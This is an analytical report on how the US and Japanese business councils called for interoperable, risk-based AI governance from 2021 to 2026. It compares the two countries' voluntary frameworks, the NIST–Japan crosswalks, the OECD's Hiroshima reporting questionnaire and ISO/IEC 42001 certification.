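# The October 2026 call by Japanese and US business councils for interoperable AI governance

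## The two business councils and the terms they use

On October 7, 2026, at the close of a two-day conference in Washington, 130 American and Japanese companies ratified a joint statement to their two governments. Their requests included AI governance that is interoperable between the countries, depends on a system's risk and use, and is based on shared international standards. The date and number of companies come from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Statement of the 63rd U.S.-Japan Business Conference* (2026). The AI request comes from a Thai-language news report, RYT9's *Japanese and US Business Leaders Urge Governments to Speed Up AI Cooperation* (2026).

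### Who belongs to the councils

The companies belong to two partner bodies, the U.S.-Japan Business Council (USJBC) for American firms and the Japan-U.S. Business Council (JUBC) for Japanese ones.

USJBC is part of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby. In *U.S.-Japan Business Council*, the Chamber says the council's work began in 1971 and that its purpose is to advocate for American business in Japan to policymakers in both countries. David Goeckeler, chief executive of the memory maker Sandisk, is chair, and Joseph Bae, co-chief executive of the investment firm KKR, is vice-chair. When Doug Peterson of S&P Global became chair in October 2020, the term was two years, according to the Chamber. The Chamber also helps run the council through Charles Freeman, its senior vice president for Asia, who sits on the board with executives from Boeing, Chevron, Cisco and other companies.

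As of August 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed 64 members. Nineteen are in medicine, mostly makers of drugs and medical equipment. Banks, insurers, energy companies and chipmakers make up much of the rest. Google, Microsoft, IBM and the AI search company Perplexity are members, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not. So the American half of the AI request comes largely from firms that buy AI or sell the hardware it runs on, and only in small part from firms that train the most capable models. Many of the buyers are in industries that are already closely regulated, such as banking and medical devices.

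Makoto Takashima, chairman of the banking group Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group, chairs the Japanese council. He succeeded Jun Sawada, chairman of the telecommunications company NTT, after the October 2025 conference. *Parliamentary Vice-Minister Ochi Receives a Courtesy Call* (2026), a notice from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), lists the vice-chairs as of January 2026. They came from Hitachi, the trading house Sumitomo Corporation, the drugmaker Astellas, the insurer Dai-ichi Life and the power generator JERA. The Japanese and US councils together represented 134 companies in 2023 and more than 120 in 2025.

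The U.S.-Japan Council, a third organisation with a confusingly similar name, is a non-profit that Japanese Americans founded in 2009 to train leaders and promote exchange between the two countries. It had no part in the October statement. It held its annual conference in Tokyo on October 15, 2026, eight days after the business councils finished in Washington, and the Japanese Prime Minister's Office (2026) published a message of congratulation.

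### From working group to minister

The business councils meet once a year, and the two countries take turns as host. The Japan Times (2018) traced JUBC's annual meeting back to 1961, but the 2026 conference was only the 63rd, a few short of one for every year since then. The councils met in Tokyo in 2023, in Washington in 2024 (*Joint Statement 61st U.S.-Japan Business Conference*, 2024), in Tokyo in 2025 and in Washington in 2026. The next conference is due in Tokyo in 2027. The pandemic interrupted this pattern, and the councils produced their *Joint Statement 58th U.S.-Japan Business Conference* (2021) at a virtual meeting.

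The councils do much of the work on their statements by sector. USJBC runs five working groups, for the digital economy, energy and infrastructure, healthcare innovation, financial services, and travel, tourism and transportation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported that executives at the 2025 conference split into breakout sessions on those same five subjects, and that the councils issued a separate joint statement for each. These sector statements are annexes to a short general statement, which in 2025 had only three headings (*Joint Statement 62nd U.S.-Japan Business Conference*, 2025). The details of the councils' position on AI are usually in the digital economy annex.

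Government officials attend the councils' meetings. In 2025 Japan's foreign minister, Takeshi Iwaya, gave the speech at the gala dinner, and a parliamentary vice-minister from the economy ministry took part in the conference. In 2026 the member companies ratified the general statement at the final session, with the five annexes attached.

The councils issued their 2025 statement in Tokyo at the start of October, but it did not reach the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, until January 8, 2026. Sawada, by then an adviser to JUBC, handed it over and explained what the conference had discussed. The Japan Times had reported in October that the statement dealt with tariffs, investment screening and business visas as well as AI. *Japan-United States of America Relations* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Takaichi said the government took the proposals seriously and wanted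 to stay in close contact with business. The ministry's short notice does not mention any particular proposal that she accepted. On the same day Sawada and Takashima gave the statement to Toshiyuki Ochi, parliamentary vice-minister at the economy ministry, and talked with him about what Japanese companies contribute to regional economies in the United States.

On June 25, 2026, Goeckeler led a delegation of eight from the American council, including Freeman, to meet Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, who coordinates policy across the Japanese government. The meeting lasted about 20 minutes. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Kihara thanked the council for the "valuable statement" it issues each year, and they then discussed economic security and investment.

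A joint statement is not binding. The councils are private associations, and the Chamber calls the contents "recommendations". Neither government has to respond to them or act on them, and the companies take on no duties to the public or each other. In 2023 the councils wrote that they had "committed to" six things, but they listed steps for the two governments to take under each one. The statement's value to its signatories is access to government, since once a year it gives senior executives a common text and a reason to present it to a minister.

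### Harmonisation, mutual recognition and interoperability

Business groups use several terms for making two countries' rules easier to comply with, and the councils have been fairly careful in choosing among them. The conference statement that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) published from Tokyo contained a request for "harmonization" of the rules for approving medicines and medical devices. For AI, the councils asked for better "interoperability". Harmonization and interoperability are different arrangements, and mutual recognition is a third.

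A bicycle helmet can illustrate all of these terms. Suppose, using invented rules, that American law requires a helmet to protect a dummy head in a fall from two metres, while Japanese law requires it to do so from one and a half metres and to have a chin strap that withstands a hard pull. A manufacturer that wants to sell the helmet in both countries pays for two rounds of testing, writes two reports and waits for two approvals.

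Harmonisation means making the rules the same. The two governments might agree on the two-metre fall plus the strap test and write both into their own laws. One test and one report would then be enough for both markets. Manufacturers gain most from this arrangement, but governments find it the hardest to agree to, because at least one of them must change its law and neither can later change the shared rule alone without breaking the agreement.

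Under mutual recognition the two laws stay different, and each country accepts tests or certificates issued under the other's rules. A helmet that had passed the American test could be sold in Osaka even if its strap had never been tested. The manufacturer again needs only one approval. Japan keeps its law but gives up the right to apply it to American helmets, and has to trust American rules and laboratories to protect Japanese cyclists well enough. Trade negotiators also use the term for a more limited deal, in which an American laboratory may carry out the Japanese test on Japan's behalf.

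Interoperable governance leaves both laws and both approvals in place. The two agencies agree to use the same dummy head, landing surface and method of recording the impact, and they publish a table matching the clauses of the two laws. The manufacturer drops the helmet once, from two metres. Because that drop is harder than the one Japan requires, the manufacturer can use the record under both laws and only has to add the strap test for Japan. Each regulator still makes its own decision and can reject the helmet.

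The manufacturer avoids more duplicated work the more the two laws overlap. If Japan banned a foam that American law required, a shared test report would not let the manufacturer sell the same helmet in both countries. With AI, a company that sells a system for sorting job applications could write one risk assessment, test the system once for unfair treatment of women or older applicants, and use the results to answer questions from authorities in both countries. It would still have to meet any duty that only one country imposes. Interoperability therefore requires less of governments than harmonisation or mutual recognition would, but it also helps companies less.

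Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish international standards, which are agreed methods for tasks such as identifying and recording the risks of a company's AI systems. If officials in Washington and Tokyo accept the same method as evidence, a company can do the work once without either country copying the other's law. The two countries could still disagree about how safe a system has to be.

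In practice, these terms are less exact than their definitions. Some writers use "interoperability" for any arrangement that lowers the cost of working under two sets of rules, including mutual recognition. The Chamber's summary of the October 2026 statement lists "regulatory harmonization" among its general aims, separately from its item on AI. Similar wording also appears outside the councils, in BSA's *US-Japan* (2026), a February submission in which the software industry's trade association urged the same two governments to encourage "interoperable risk-based technology governance approaches".

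### Rules that follow risk and use

Risk-based rules set stricter requirements for AI systems that could do more harm, usually judged by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. A program that recommends films might face no special duties, while one that looks for tumours in X-rays might need clinical testing, a doctor's supervision and a record of its mistakes. It is hard to decide who should rank the risks and on what evidence. Two countries can both call their rules risk-based and still put the same product in different classes, in which case the shared label does little to simplify compliance for companies.

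Use-based rules set duties according to what an AI system is used for, and those duties fall mainly on the company that uses it. A single language model may write advertisements for a shop, screen loan applications for a bank and summarise patients' records for a hospital. The shop might have no duties beyond ordinary consumer law, while the bank might have to give reasons for refusing a loan and the hospital might have to prove that the summaries leave out nothing a doctor needs.

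Use-based and risk-based approaches usually appear together, because how a system is used is a convenient guide to its risk, but a law can take one approach without the other. A law requiring every chatbot to disclose that it is a machine would be based on use but not risk, since it would treat a chatbot for recipes the same as one for people in crisis. A law requiring developers to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons would be based on risk, regardless of the model's intended use.

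That second law is of a different type, in which the trigger is a fact about the model or its developer. The trigger may be capability (what the model can do in tests), training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it), or the developer's revenue. Lawmakers choose such triggers mainly to cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, regardless of how customers use them.

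Compute has the attraction that a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and D is the number of word-fragments, called tokens, in its training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover that model and would leave out one trained on half as much text. Yet the smaller model might turn out to be the more dangerous of the two if its makers had better data or better methods. Capability is closer to the thing lawmakers worry about, but somebody has to design the tests, and a model can have abilities that the tests miss. Revenue is easy to read from a company's accounts and spares small firms the paperwork, though it reveals nothing about the model itself.

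Use-based rules apply when somebody uses a system for a purpose the rules cover, so they do little about what happens earlier or outside any declared purpose, such as the theft of a model from its developer or a dangerous experiment inside the developer's own laboratory. They also spread responsibility widely. A rule about AI in lending binds every bank that uses it, while a high enough compute threshold might bind only a dozen developers in the world. Most of the councils' members are used to this responsibility. Citi and MetLife already answer to financial regulators for their decisions about customers, and Zimmer Biomet, which makes artificial joints, already has to satisfy health authorities in both countries. For Google and Microsoft, the choice of trigger determines how much of the duty stays with the company that trained the model and how much passes to its customers.

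## What the councils asked for on AI, 2021 to 2025

From 2021 the councils wanted AI governance to be voluntary where possible and stricter only where the risk was greater. In 2023, after chatbots spread and several governments began drafting AI laws, they added a general request for interoperability between the two countries. Over the next two years, the top priority in their general statements became research funding and later trade.

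### The American comments of March 2021

Some of the councils' later wording first appeared in a document the American side wrote alone. On January 15, 2021, METI published an interim report by a committee of experts on how to put general AI principles into practice. The American council and its parent body sent comments, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) published in March. They supported the committee's preference for non-binding guidelines. There were then few specific standards for measuring AI systems, and the two groups thought businesses were more likely to adopt guidelines drawn up with advice from everyone concerned.

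The councils also urged Japan to name areas where it could work with the United States on AI governance, and suggested two. The governments could cooperate on voluntary frameworks, since Congress had directed NIST, the US standards agency, to write one for managing AI risk. Regulators in finance, transport, healthcare and data protection could also talk to their foreign counterparts about AI in their sectors.

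Business groups were already using the word "interoperable" by then. In 2020 the Chamber had started a Forum on Global AI Governance with Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, and Orgalim, a European industry association, to discuss interoperable approaches. Officials from METI and Japan's communications ministry took part.

In the comments to METI, the American side argued that the same application, put to the same use, can be more or less risky depending on how a business runs it. A program that screens loan applications, for example, is riskier at a bank that sends out refusals automatically than at one where a loan officer checks each refusal. The American side also argued that company size is a poor measure of risk, because a small start-up with highly sensitive data may present more risk than an established company that uses AI on a large scale.

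If that is right, a regulator cannot judge the risk from the product or industry alone and has to know each firm's safeguards. The American side concluded that businesses are "often the best positioned to weigh tradeoffs". Companies usually know their own systems best, but when a bank wrongly refuses an applicant, the harm falls at least partly on the applicant, who has no say in how the bank weighs those tradeoffs.

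The American side also wanted governance frameworks to address concrete harm to individuals that evidence links to AI use. This test would prevent rules against imaginary problems, but it would also delay rules against harms that nobody has suffered yet. That delay is a serious drawback when each new model can do things the last one could not.

METI's experts had noted that supervisors might use the non-binding guidelines as a minimum standard in some areas, which could make them binding in practice. The American side did not reject this, but asked that every agency interpret the guidelines in the same way.

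### Global standards and voluntary rules, 2021 and 2022

AI was a minor subject when the two councils met online in October 2021. Their general statement had three headings (pandemic recovery, carbon neutrality and supply chains) and did not mention AI. AI was the fourth of six items in their digital economy supplement, after data flows, privacy and 5G networks.

In that item the U.S.-Japan Business Council and Japan-U.S. Business Council asked for global, industry-led AI standards reached by consensus, "not closed ones in specific regions". They did not name the regions, but Europe is a plausible candidate because the European Commission had proposed its AI Act six months earlier, with binding duties for systems it classed as high-risk. The councils also wanted flexible, risk-based governance frameworks, developed through a transparent and voluntary process with many kinds of participants.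 They hoped both governments would keep supporting discussion in the OECD's network of AI experts and the Global Partnership on AI.

The councils were also worried about the cost of regulation, and asked for the costs and benefits of any responsibilities that governments placed on companies and others to be weighed carefully. They wanted the governments to hold detailed discussions with industry on how to "manage and equitably classify AI systems on risk". They accepted that AI systems would be classified by risk and wanted to take part before governments set the classes, but they proposed no classes of their own and did not say who should assign systems to them.

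In their 2021 supplement, the councils used "interoperability" for data rules and "interoperable" for 5G equipment, but neither word for AI. Their later requests on AI look much like their requests on cybersecurity in that supplement. There they urged both governments to start any new cybersecurity policy from existing documents, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and an international standard, ISO/IEC 27103. NIST had not yet written its AI framework, so for AI the councils could only describe the kind of document they wanted.

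The councils met in Washington the following October, by then representing 135 companies. Their general statement, published in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Statement 59th U.S.-Japan Business Conference* (2022), addressed AI only under healthcare. They asked the governments to commit to flexible, risk-based frameworks and to work across borders on "sound and interoperable practices in healthcare". Companies, academics and civil society would help ensure that patients trusted AI. The statement's request for interoperability in AI was therefore limited to healthcare, where companies already need approval from regulators in each country before they can sell a drug or a device.

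The councils kept most of the previous year's AI passage in the 2022 digital economy annex, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published in Japanese and English. They again asked for industry-led global standards, voluntary and risk-based governance, and cooperation on risk classes and costs, but removed the phrase about closed regional standards.

Most of the new wording was about promoting AI. The councils called on the governments to keep leading in its development and use under the Competitiveness and Resilience (CoRe) Partnership, a US-Japan agreement that included joint research and exchanges of researchers. They also said policy should aim to encourage private investment and maximize the social benefit of new uses of AI.

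In 2021 the councils asked for global leadership on ethical principles such as fairness, explainability and accountability. In 2022 they asked the governments to lead in drawing up both ethical principles and standards. This was a larger request, because an outsider can check a company's conduct against a standard more easily than against a principle.

### Generative AI and the request for interoperability, 2023

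OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, seven weeks after the Washington conference. When the councils next met, in Tokyo in October 2023, they made AI governance one of the six main requests in their general statement. It comes third, after energy and semiconductors, in the text that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) published. The councils wrote that technology "including generative AI" was advancing rapidly and that its social risks urgently needed to be reduced. They listed invasion of privacy, the spread of misinformation and of confidential information, and the loss of jobs. They had named good principles but no particular harms in the AI passages of 2021 and 2022.

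They recommended that the two governments work more closely with each other and with companies on "optimal governance", including better interoperability. They also wanted the governments to promote the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had begun that year, as a basis for safe use of AI. The remaining recommendations were for technical standards, investment in cybersecurity and wider access to the digital economy.

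In 2021 the councils asked for industry-led standards alongside voluntary governance, and did not mention international rules for AI. In 2023 they asked for the standardisation "necessary for the formulation of international rules". They seem to have accepted that rules were coming and turned their attention to what the rules would contain.

The councils gave their reasons in the digital economy annex. In the versions published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the English title of its AI item is still about promoting the use of AI, but much of the Japanese text is about governance. One reason was that they wanted governance to catch up with generative AI. They endorsed "agile governance", in which governments keep revising their rules as the technology changes. The G7's digital ministers had recognised that idea in April 2023.

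The councils' other reason was that AI legislation was under way in several places, including the United States, Japan and the European Union. They considered it essential that the rules and standards be compatible, so that companies could use AI properly around the world. The European Union was the furthest ahead, and its institutions agreed on the AI Act two months after the conference.

Interoperability matters more to a company once countries turn voluntary guidance into law. If two countries' guidance conflicts, a company can ignore one with little consequence, but it has to comply with both countries' laws.

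The councils were more specific about the United States and Japan. They named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, and "Japan's AI governance framework" as a good basis for interoperability between the two countries. They reasoned that both sides valued agile governance, a risk-based approach and innovation, and wanted to promote safety, transparency and accountability. The American council had suggested something similar to METI in 2021, before NIST had published its framework.

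The councils did not say which Japanese guidelines they meant. Japan did not publish its current voluntary guidance for companies, the AI Guidelines for Business, until April 2024, so they may have meant the non-binding guidelines that METI's experts had favoured in 2021.

A larger difficulty is that the AI RMF is voluntary, and so was Japan's guidance. Matching the two would let a company reuse a risk assessment written for one when it followed the other, but it would not make American and Japanese laws compatible. The councils had just given the spread of AI laws as their reason for wanting compatible rules, yet they offered no bilateral method for making those laws compatible. They only asked both governments to show leadership, in the spirit of the G7 ministers' declaration. The Japanese text uses two terms, *sōgo gokansei* (mutual compatibility) for rules and standards across the world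 and *sōgo un'yōsei* (interoperability) for governance between the two countries. The councils defined neither, so the difference may be only stylistic.

In its March 2021 comments, the American side called for voluntary standards, frameworks and codes of practice to bridge the gap between AI principles and practice. It added that initiatives with many participants were the best way to find gaps and get people in the field to address them. Both points appear in the 2023 annex, one after the other and in nearly the same words, so the American council probably supplied at least some of the text that the Japanese companies also adopted.

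The councils then warned governments not to let rules on misinformation, disinformation and ethics get in the way of innovation. Yet their general statement had listed misinformation among the risks that needed urgent action, and in the annex itself they had welcomed the G7's plan to discuss foreign disinformation. These positions are compatible, since a company can want less misinformation and still fear a badly written law against it. But the councils did not say which rules worried them or what they would accept instead. A year earlier, they had asked the same governments to lead in writing ethical standards.

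The warning replaced a broader concern. The councils no longer asked for cooperation on classifying systems by risk or for a balance between the costs and benefits of regulation. They also replaced the passage's references to the OECD's expert network and the Global Partnership on AI with a reference to the G7. They added a paragraph on AI's heavy electricity use, calling for more efficient systems and mass production of the advanced chips these would need.

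AI governance received little public attention even in the year when the councils gave it the most space. A report on Nordot, a Japanese news site, covered semiconductor supply, tensions with China and clean energy before mentioning international rules for AI in its last sentence.

### The Keidanren and chambers' statement of February 2024

Four months after the Tokyo conference, three other business groups made a similar request through the two governments' regular Dialogue on Digital Economy, which Japanese and American industry had advised since 2012. For the Dialogue's February 2024 meeting, Keidanren, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan put forward the *Joint Statement 2024 from US-Japan Digital Economy Private Working Group* (2024), whose first subject was AI.

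Like the councils, the three groups supported the Hiroshima AI Process and wanted flexible, risk-based approaches that respected voluntary efforts by industry. They were more specific than the councils about the means, naming the AI RMF and the international standards of ISO/IEC (ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology) and listing what such documents can help with: data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness, security and reducing bias. An official who wanted companies to use one set of records in both countries could start from that list, which was more practical than anything in the councils' 2023 annex.

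The three groups named no Japanese framework, but they asked the governments to keep international rules aligned "with the domestic regulation in both countries". In return, they offered industry's support for self-regulation "where appropriate" to address risks such as intellectual property infringement. They asked for "harmonization" of cybersecurity regulation and standards where possible, but did not use that word for AI.

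The governments responded within three weeks. In a joint statement of February 27, they welcomed what the three groups had presented (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *第14回デジタルエコノミーに関する日米対話に係る共同声明*, 2024). This did not commit either government to a particular AI policy, but it put the business proposals into the record of an official dialogue.

The similarity between the two business texts is weaker evidence of wide consensus than it seems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce helped write the February statement, and the American council is part of the Chamber. Keidanren had also worked with the Chamber on AI governance since 2020.

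### Research funding and tariffs, 2024 and 2025

The U.S.-Japan Business Council and Japan-U.S. Business Council represented 136 companies when they met in Washington in October 2024, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2024 61st USJBC-JUBC Joint Statement* (2024). In the first of six main requests, they urged both governments to increase their support for research in semiconductors, large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and quantum computing, with the aim of "cementing U.S. and Japanese leadership" in these technologies. The main request on AI a year earlier had been about how to govern it, but none of the six headings in 2024 mentions AI governance.

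AI remained in the digital economy annex, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed "Promote trustworthy AI" third of five items, in a heading that also covered digital skills for workers. The councils may well have repeated their 2023 request under that heading, which shows only what they chose to emphasise. At the conference, the Chamber's Charles Freeman named AI, chips, quantum technology and biotechnology as fields in which the two countries were deepening their cooperation (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024).

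By the Tokyo conference of October 2025, President Donald Trump's tariffs had changed what the companies most wanted from their governments. The U.S.-Japan Business Council and Japan-U.S. Business Council cut the general statement to three headings and put trade and investment first, ahead of critical and emerging technologies. They demanded that both governments "secure transparency and predictability" in trade and investment. According to The Japan Times, Jun Sawada, then chair of the Japanese council, told reporters, "We have a sense of danger over the unpredictable situation."

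AI was still on the programme, sharing one of five plenary discussions with other emerging technologies, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Tokyo Summit U.S. Chamber Convenes 62nd U.S.-Japan Business Conference*. In the Chamber's digital economy annex, the heading had become "Advance the Implementation of Trusted AI", again third of five. "Implementation" suggests more interest in using AI than in the rules for it, though one word in a heading is weak evidence.

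The councils' best-known phrase on AI from that year became public through a Jiji Press report, which The Nation Thailand also published as *Japan, US biz leaders call for transparency in trade, investment* (2025). The business leaders stressed that the public and private sectors should work together on "transparent, accountable, and risk-aware" AI. The councils' AI passages had included transparency and accountability since 2021, but "risk-aware" is looser than the "risk-based" of earlier years. A company can find out which duties a risk-based rule places on it, whereas "risk-aware" describes the attitude of the people who develop AI, and a company could fit that description without any rule.

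The table gives the councils' main AI request in each year, with the frameworks they named for AI.

| Year | Main AI request | Frameworks named |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Global standards led by industry; flexible, risk-based and voluntary governance | None |
| 2022 | The same, with ethical standards and more private investment; interoperable practices in healthcare | None |
| 2023 | Interoperable governance and compatible national rules | AI RMF; "Japan's AI governance framework"; Hiroshima AI Process |
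| 2024 | Research support for large language models; trustworthy AI | None in the headings |
| 2025 | Cooperation on "transparent, accountable, and risk-aware" AI | None in the headings or press reports |

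## How US and Japanese AI guidance has been matched since 2023

The G7 had already agreed on a plan for interoperable AI governance in spring 2023, before the councils asked for it that October. By September 2024, US and Japanese agencies had published tables matching their main sets of AI guidance. Companies can now also use a common questionnaire and an international standard. All of these are voluntary.

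### The G7 action plan and the Hiroshima code

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, and on April 30, 2023 issued an action plan for interoperability between "tools for trustworthy AI", including risk assessments, audits and possible certification schemes (G7, 2023). Members resolved to publicise the work on international AI standards, help more people take part in it and encourage adoption of the results. They also planned a workshop on how governance frameworks could work together. But the G7 set no deadlines, named no standard for members to adopt and did not define interoperability.

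Japan held the G7 presidency that year and had its own reason for wanting such a plan. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper on Japanese AI policy from the think tank CSIS, explains that Japan knows it cannot set standards by market power, as the United States can, or lead global standardisation, as the European Union does. It therefore leaves other countries' rules alone and seeks agreement on the principles behind them. The paper even argues that Japan's AI strategy focuses more on interoperability than on reducing AI risks at home.

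The Hiroshima AI Process began at the G7 summit a month after the Takasaki meeting. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the ministers adopted a set of principles in December 2023 for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, and a more detailed code of conduct for developers. The code lists 11 recommended actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly on their systems and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

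At first nobody could tell whether companies were following the code. In March 2024 the G7 turned to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which wrote a questionnaire and opened it to companies on February 7, 2025. The original version had 39 questions in seven sections. Companies answer in their own words and the OECD publishes the answers, so a customer or official in Japan or the US can read how NTT in Tokyo and Microsoft in Redmond answered the same questions.

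### Who has answered, and how well

By November 30, 2026, the OECD had listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Many companies reported in both years, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten. Google took part in the first round, according to the OECD (2025). Meta and xAI have never reported. The list also includes reports from the operator of the Paris metro and a Korean preparatory school.

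Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which had none in the first round. Japan had eight and the United States seven. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on May 28. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations then pledged to complete it. They included Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI, but none of these three had a 2026 report on the list six months later.

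Among the American council's members, Google and Microsoft have answered the questionnaire, but IBM and Perplexity have not. No large bank, insurer or drugmaker has answered, although such companies make up much of the council's membership. They may have thought the questionnaire was for AI developers. Version 2.0 has separate routes for companies that train models, those that build applications and those that use AI in their own work.

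Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined company policy with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Most did not separate current practices from planned ones. Several described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but few gave error rates or test scores. Some developers sent readers to other web pages instead of answering. A Japanese bank could learn a good deal about two American suppliers from these reports but still be unable to compare them.

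Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something and not how. Better questions might produce better answers, but they could also put companies off, since a company with weak practices has little reason to fill in a form that makes the weakness obvious. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed scoring the reports, participants objected. Version 2.0 has a more structured form. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by September 1, 2026, so the best evidence on quality still comes from the first round.

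The OECD does not check the answers before publishing them, and it warns companies that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". Answering the questionnaire therefore shows that a company was willing to describe its practices publicly, but does not satisfy any American or Japanese requirement.

### The two sets of guidance

In 2023, the councils proposed the AI RMF and a Japanese framework, which they did not name, as a basis for interoperability. Japan's main AI guidance for companies was then a set of non-binding guidelines that METI had issued in January 2022, and the government was already preparing to replace them.

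NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) is written for organisations of any size in any industry. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. An insurer that wants software to estimate the cost of car repairs from photographs, for example, could apply the framework to it.

Under "govern", the insurer decides who may approve the software and who is responsible for its mistakes. Under "map", it records how staff will use the estimates, whom a bad estimate would hurt and what might cause one, such as a photograph taken at night. Under "measure", it compares estimates with real garage bills and checks whether the software does worse on older cars. Under "manage", it decides what to fix, sends doubtful cases to a human assessor and plans how to switch the software off. Governing is continuous, and the insurer can repeat the other three functions for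 each system it uses. NIST breaks each function into numbered items, such as "Measure 2.11", which covers fairness and bias.

Japan's communications ministry and METI published the AI Guidelines for Business on April 19, 2024. The document merged earlier Japanese guidelines and added material on generative AI, in line with the Hiroshima code. The main text defines terms, describes the kind of society the government wants AI to serve, and gives ten principles: human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. Long appendices explain how to apply the principles.

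The Guidelines also sort companies by role, with an appendix for each role. In the repair example, the firm that trained the model is a developer, the firm that sells it as a finished service is a provider, and the insurer is a business user. The AI RMF is arranged mainly by task, so officials could not match the two documents line by line.

Although both documents are voluntary, Japanese companies may feel more pressure to follow theirs. CSIS notes that most Japanese businesses accept and comply with such government guidance, which it attributes to relations between government and industry in Japan. But the guidance often fails to reach smaller firms, and people who mean harm will ignore it.

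### Inside the crosswalks

In November 2023 American and Japanese ministers encouraged NIST to work with the Japanese agency that would host a new AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI). The councils had made their request a month earlier, but the timing is weak evidence that they influenced the ministers, since the G7 plan predated both. NIST and Japan AISI later produced two crosswalks, or matching tables. Japan AISI (2025) dates the first to April 30, 2024, 11 days after the Guidelines came out, and the second to September 18. Japan AISI also published a Japanese translation of the AI RMF that July.

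The first table, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, compares terms. Its definitions of accuracy nearly match. In the AI RMF, accuracy means how close results are to true values or values accepted as true. In the Guidelines, it means that the AI "works satisfactorily for the requirements". If the insurer has compared 5,000 estimates with garage bills and found the errors small enough for its purposes, it has evidence of accuracy under both definitions. If it has only asked its assessors whether they are happy with the software, it might meet the Japanese definition but not the American one.

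The AI RMF calls systems resilient if they can withstand unexpected events or, when they must fail, "degrade safely and gracefully". NIST and Japan AISI found no clear mention of resilience in the Japanese Guidelines, which concentrate on security, and no Japanese definition of privacy or explainability. The AI RMF also leaves some Japanese terms undefined, such as "human-centric", which in the Guidelines means, at a minimum, that companies must not violate constitutional or internationally recognised human rights.

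The second table, NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, compares 39 topics. The AI RMF's guidance on retiring an AI system emphasises procedures and responsibilities for shutting it down safely, while the Guidelines focus on what to tell the people concerned after its use ends. An American insurer that followed the AI RMF would know who switches off its repair software and in what order. In Japan, it would also need to plan what to tell customers and repair shops.

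Another row of the crosswalk covers attacks on AI systems. Both documents treat such attacks as a risk, but only the AI RMF emphasises red teaming as a way to prepare for them. Japan AISI filled much of that gap a week later with its own guide to red teaming, which the crosswalk does not mention.

NIST and Japan AISI noted differences on only six of the 39 topics. Four of the six were deployment, diversity among the people who work on AI, "drift" (a change in a system's performance over time) and ready-made models that a company gets from someone else. For the remaining 33, they wrote "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means they identified no major conceptual difference, not that none exists. Privacy, explainability and resilience are among the 33, even though the first crosswalk had shown that the Guidelines do not define them.

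The match on fairness is also loose. NIST lists eight items from the AI RMF beside 28 passages from the Guidelines, without pairing any item with any passage. A company that has tested its software for bias can use the crosswalk to find the relevant passages in the Guidelines, but it still has to judge whether its test covers them.

At least one row seems to contain a mistake. Security is the fifth of the ten Japanese principles, but the row on security and resilience lists the eighth, which is about education. The fifth is instead the only Japanese passage listed in the row on "risky emergent behavior", meaning harmful things a system does that nobody designed it to do. Such behaviour is a central worry about frontier models, so one passage about security is weak support for "No differences noted".

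### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

A crosswalk helps a company reuse its own records, but nobody outside the company has checked them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, offers a way to add an outside check. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. The crosswalk diagram in Japan AISI (2024) shows the standard beside the AI RMF and other references, such as Singapore's AI Verify.

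To get a certificate, a company hires an independent certification body. Its auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and look for evidence that people follow the procedures. They return periodically to check. The certificate covers a stated scope, which may be the whole company or a single product line, so a customer has to read the scope before relying on it.

A certificate is good evidence that the company has a working process for finding and handling AI risks. It does not prove that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe, because the standard sets no pass mark for these. The insurer could hold a certificate even if its software underestimated the cost of repairing old cars, provided it had assessed that risk, decided the errors were tolerable and recorded its reasons. In the helmet example, the certificate would cover how the factory manages quality, and the helmet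 itself would still need an impact test.

American and Japanese companies can be certified to the same ISO standard, which makes it simpler to use across borders than a crosswalk. A company could also match its ISO records to the AI RMF, and then the AI RMF to the Guidelines. But each match is approximate, and a gap missed in one table may go unnoticed in the next.

### No legal recognition, and two moving texts

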